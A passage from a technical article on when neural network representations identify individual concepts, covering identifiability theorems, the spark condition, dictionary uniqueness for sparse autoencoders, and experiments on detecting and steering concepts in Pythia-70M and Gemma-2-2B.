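Other approaches need no special datasets but assume more about the concepts themselves. Theorem 4.3 of Zhou and Klindt gives conditions under which each neuron represents one latent. The label comes first and the latents depend on it, as when a person thinks of a digit and then writes it. Each latent is non-negative and follows an exponential distribution, with small values most common, and the latents are independent once the label is known. The network has the same number of neurons as latents, and the neurons' activity can't be negative. The result applies to the network with the lowest average squared activity among those that predict the labels optimally and have a given total within-class variance in their activity.

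By linear identifiability, the representation is h = Az. When one latent is positive and all others are zero, the activities are proportional to that latent's column of A, so no entry of A can be negative. The rest of the argument compares the cost of separate and mixed neurons. Let z₁ and z₂ be exponential with mean 1, which also gives them variance 1:

| Neuron | Variance | Squared mean | Average squared activity |
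|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Mixing latents raises the mean activity without raising the variance, and since A has no negative entries, no other part of the mixture can offset this increase. In the most efficient network, each neuron therefore encodes one latent, and because A is invertible, each latent has its own neuron.

In this setting, latents can be correlated only through the labels. If some labels raise the means of two latents together, the latents are positively correlated over the whole dataset, which increases the penalty on mixed neurons further. But the theorem also requires the product of all the latents' means to be the same for every label. The paper doesn't mention that this rules out positive correlation when there are only two latents, because a label that doubles one mean must halve the other. Two concepts can be positively correlated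 only if other latents offset them.

Simulations suggest that some violations matter much more than others. Zhou and Klindt measured the average correlation between each of five latents and its matching neuron:

| Condition | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| reference | 0.994 |
| latents with a correlation of 0.5 within each class | 0.968 |
| product of means varies strongly between classes | 0.662 |
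| the same, with a separate bias for each label | 0.962 |
| 10% of latent values change sign | 0.770 |
| half of latent values change sign | 0.049 |
| no weight decay | 0.829 |

Moderate correlation within classes had little effect, although the theorem's assumptions rule it out. The result failed when latents could be positive or negative. A network whose neurons could be negative still reached 0.968 with weight decay, so the constraint on the neurons seems to matter less in practice than the signs of the latents. Weight decay mainly made training more reliable. Without it, only three of ten networks reached 0.90 within a million updates, compared with all ten at the strongest setting.

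### Sparse concepts and the spark condition

Theorem 4.4 covers the case where the label depends on the latents and the latents outnumber the dimensions used for prediction. Several latents must then share dimensions, and no linear readout can recover all of them. The theorem assumes that at most k latents are nonzero in any input.

Suppose that a network has two dimensions for three concepts:

| | woman | nurse | past tense |
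|---|---|---|---|
| first dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| second dimension | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Here any two columns are independent, but the third is the sum of the others, so the spark is 3. If only one concept can be present at a time, each representation has a single explanation, and (1, 1) must mean past tense. If two can be present, (1, 1) could also come from a present-tense text about a female nurse.

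The general condition is that A has a spark greater than 2k. If two different inputs had the same representation, A would map the difference between their latents to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns of A would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out. A network can meet the condition only if it uses at least 2k dimensions for prediction, however many concepts there are.

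The condition concerns the true matrix A\*, which turns latents into the quantities that determine the label. The theorem shows that an optimal network also satisfies the condition, because it must reproduce the correct log-odds and so maps a vector to zero exactly when A\* does. Two sparse inputs that can be distinguished by their labels therefore never have the same representation in the part of the network used for prediction.

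The theorem allows any correlation between the latents, because its condition concerns only how many are present at once. Correlation can still make that condition harder to meet, because concepts that occur together raise k, and a higher k requires more dimensions. In the table, k = 1 means that no text is about a female nurse, but 45% of the texts in the invented data are.

Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 latents in eight dimensions, with one to three present at a time. When the matrix A was known, a sparse decoder recovered the latents almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explained only about half of their variation. When the decoder also had to learn A from the representations, the average correlation with the true latents was 0.86 with one latent present at a time and fell markedly with more. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model must also learn A, which is the harder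 task. Theorem 4.4 guarantees that each latent vector can be recovered only when A is known.

### When a sparse description is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address this gap in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by assuming that every representation is a sum of at most K directions with non-negative strengths, drawn from a much larger collection called a dictionary. They show in Theorem 1 that this dictionary is then essentially unique. Another dictionary of the same size can't describe every input exactly with at most K directions, and no dictionary of any size can do so with a maximum below K. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

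The theorem requires inputs for every combination of K features, with strengths that vary enough to rule out simple relations between them. These combinations can be very rare, so the strength of the correlation doesn't affect uniqueness. But features that are only present or absent don't meet the requirement for varying strengths. If "woman" and "nurse" always have strength 1, adding a direction for "female nurse" to the dictionary reduces the maximum number of active features from two to one and, with the invented probabilities, the average from 1 to 0.55. An autoencoder with room for a third feature and a penalty on active features would therefore reduce this penalty by learning the combination, and the reduction would be larger the stronger the correlation.

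Peng and colleagues also study autoencoders that are too small to learn the whole dictionary. They show that larger autoencoders should recover more of the features, starting with the most common. This result requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. They note that no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together. Under a further theorem, large autoencoders should recover both features even when one implies the other, as "nurse" would imply "woman" in data without male nurses.

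To test the theory, the team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. In the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Across five collections of text, pairs of autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

The comparison between collections is the most relevant to correlation. Principal components follow the correlations in the text a researcher uses, as s and d did for height and foot length, so they change with the collection. Sparse features evidently depend less on the collection. Agreement between autoencoders doesn't prove that the shared features are single concepts, however, because a common combination such as "female nurse" could also appear in several collections.

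### A test with known concepts

These papers use invented languages and simulated latents, so they don't show how well the methods work inside a trained language model. Mueller and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using 382,459 generated sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The sentences varied in voice and tense (two values each), sentiment (three) and domain (four). Because the models stayed frozen, the experiment can't show whether they had merged concepts that were correlated in their own training text.

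For each concept value, the researchers found the feature or classifier output most correlated with the true label. Linear classifiers, which learn from labels, got worse once the correlation between positive sentiment and science passed 0.5, but they still did best up to 0.9. Among the methods without labels, autoencoders trained on differences did best or nearly best, and their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 1.0.

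The last figure needs some caution because it is unclear how complete the correlation was at 1.0. The appendix describes increasing the share of positive sentences within science while keeping sentiment uniform in the other domains. With four equally common domains, that alone could produce a correlation of at most 0.58, because many positive sentences would still be about other subjects. The team also says it chose examples to match the desired correlation as closely as possible. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. The training on differences supplies one such assumption if sentiment and domain sometimes change separately within pairs.

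Every concept could be recovered almost perfectly from the autoencoders' features taken together, but the information about each concept was spread across many features. When classifiers could use only a limited number of features, their accuracy generally kept improving until they had about ten. This is weaker than the one-to-one match between features and concepts in the identification theorems.

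### Finding a concept and changing it

Most features responded to only one concept, but steering with a single feature often changed several concepts. The table shows selectivity averaged over features. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on all values of other concepts.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
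|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These ratios make the side effects look larger than they are, because the denominator adds up seven to nine separate effects. A selectivity of 0.84 means the average unintended effect is about 15% of the intended one, and 0.25 means it is about half. Even so, the autoencoders trained on differences, which were among the best at finding concepts in correlated data, were less selective than the Top-K type, which keeps a fixed number of its largest features. A stronger correlation in the data didn't consistently lower selectivity, so the correlation that the team introduced is not the main cause of the side effects.

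One possible cause is that detecting and changing a concept use different vectors. An autoencoder's encoder weights determine when a feature responds, while steering adds the feature's decoder vector to the representation. In the earlier representation h = G(1, 0) + O(1, 1), suppose a feature has the encoder weights that read gender, (1, −1). If its decoder vector is (1, 0), steering changes gender alone. If it is (1, −1), steering changes the reading of gender by 2 and that of occupation by −1. The feature responds to the same inputs in both cases, so testing its responses can't distinguish them. With a single feature per concept, accurate reconstruction would require the decoder vector to be (1, 0), but it constrains each decoder vector much less when a concept is spread over ten features.

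The choice of feature may also matter. Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlates most with a concept, which selects for features that detect the concept in the input. They cite a 2025 finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that these features hardly overlap with the ones that control the concept in the output.

Later layers can also spread the effect of a change, but they can't explain all of these results. In Pythia-70M, the autoencoders trained on differences and the classifiers that measured the effects of steering both used the last layer. With no layers in between, any side effect must come from the decoder vector or the classifiers. The effects of two features should also add up almost exactly, as they did, because the decoder and the classifiers' scores are both linear. For these autoencoders, additivity is therefore no evidence that the model processes the concepts separately.
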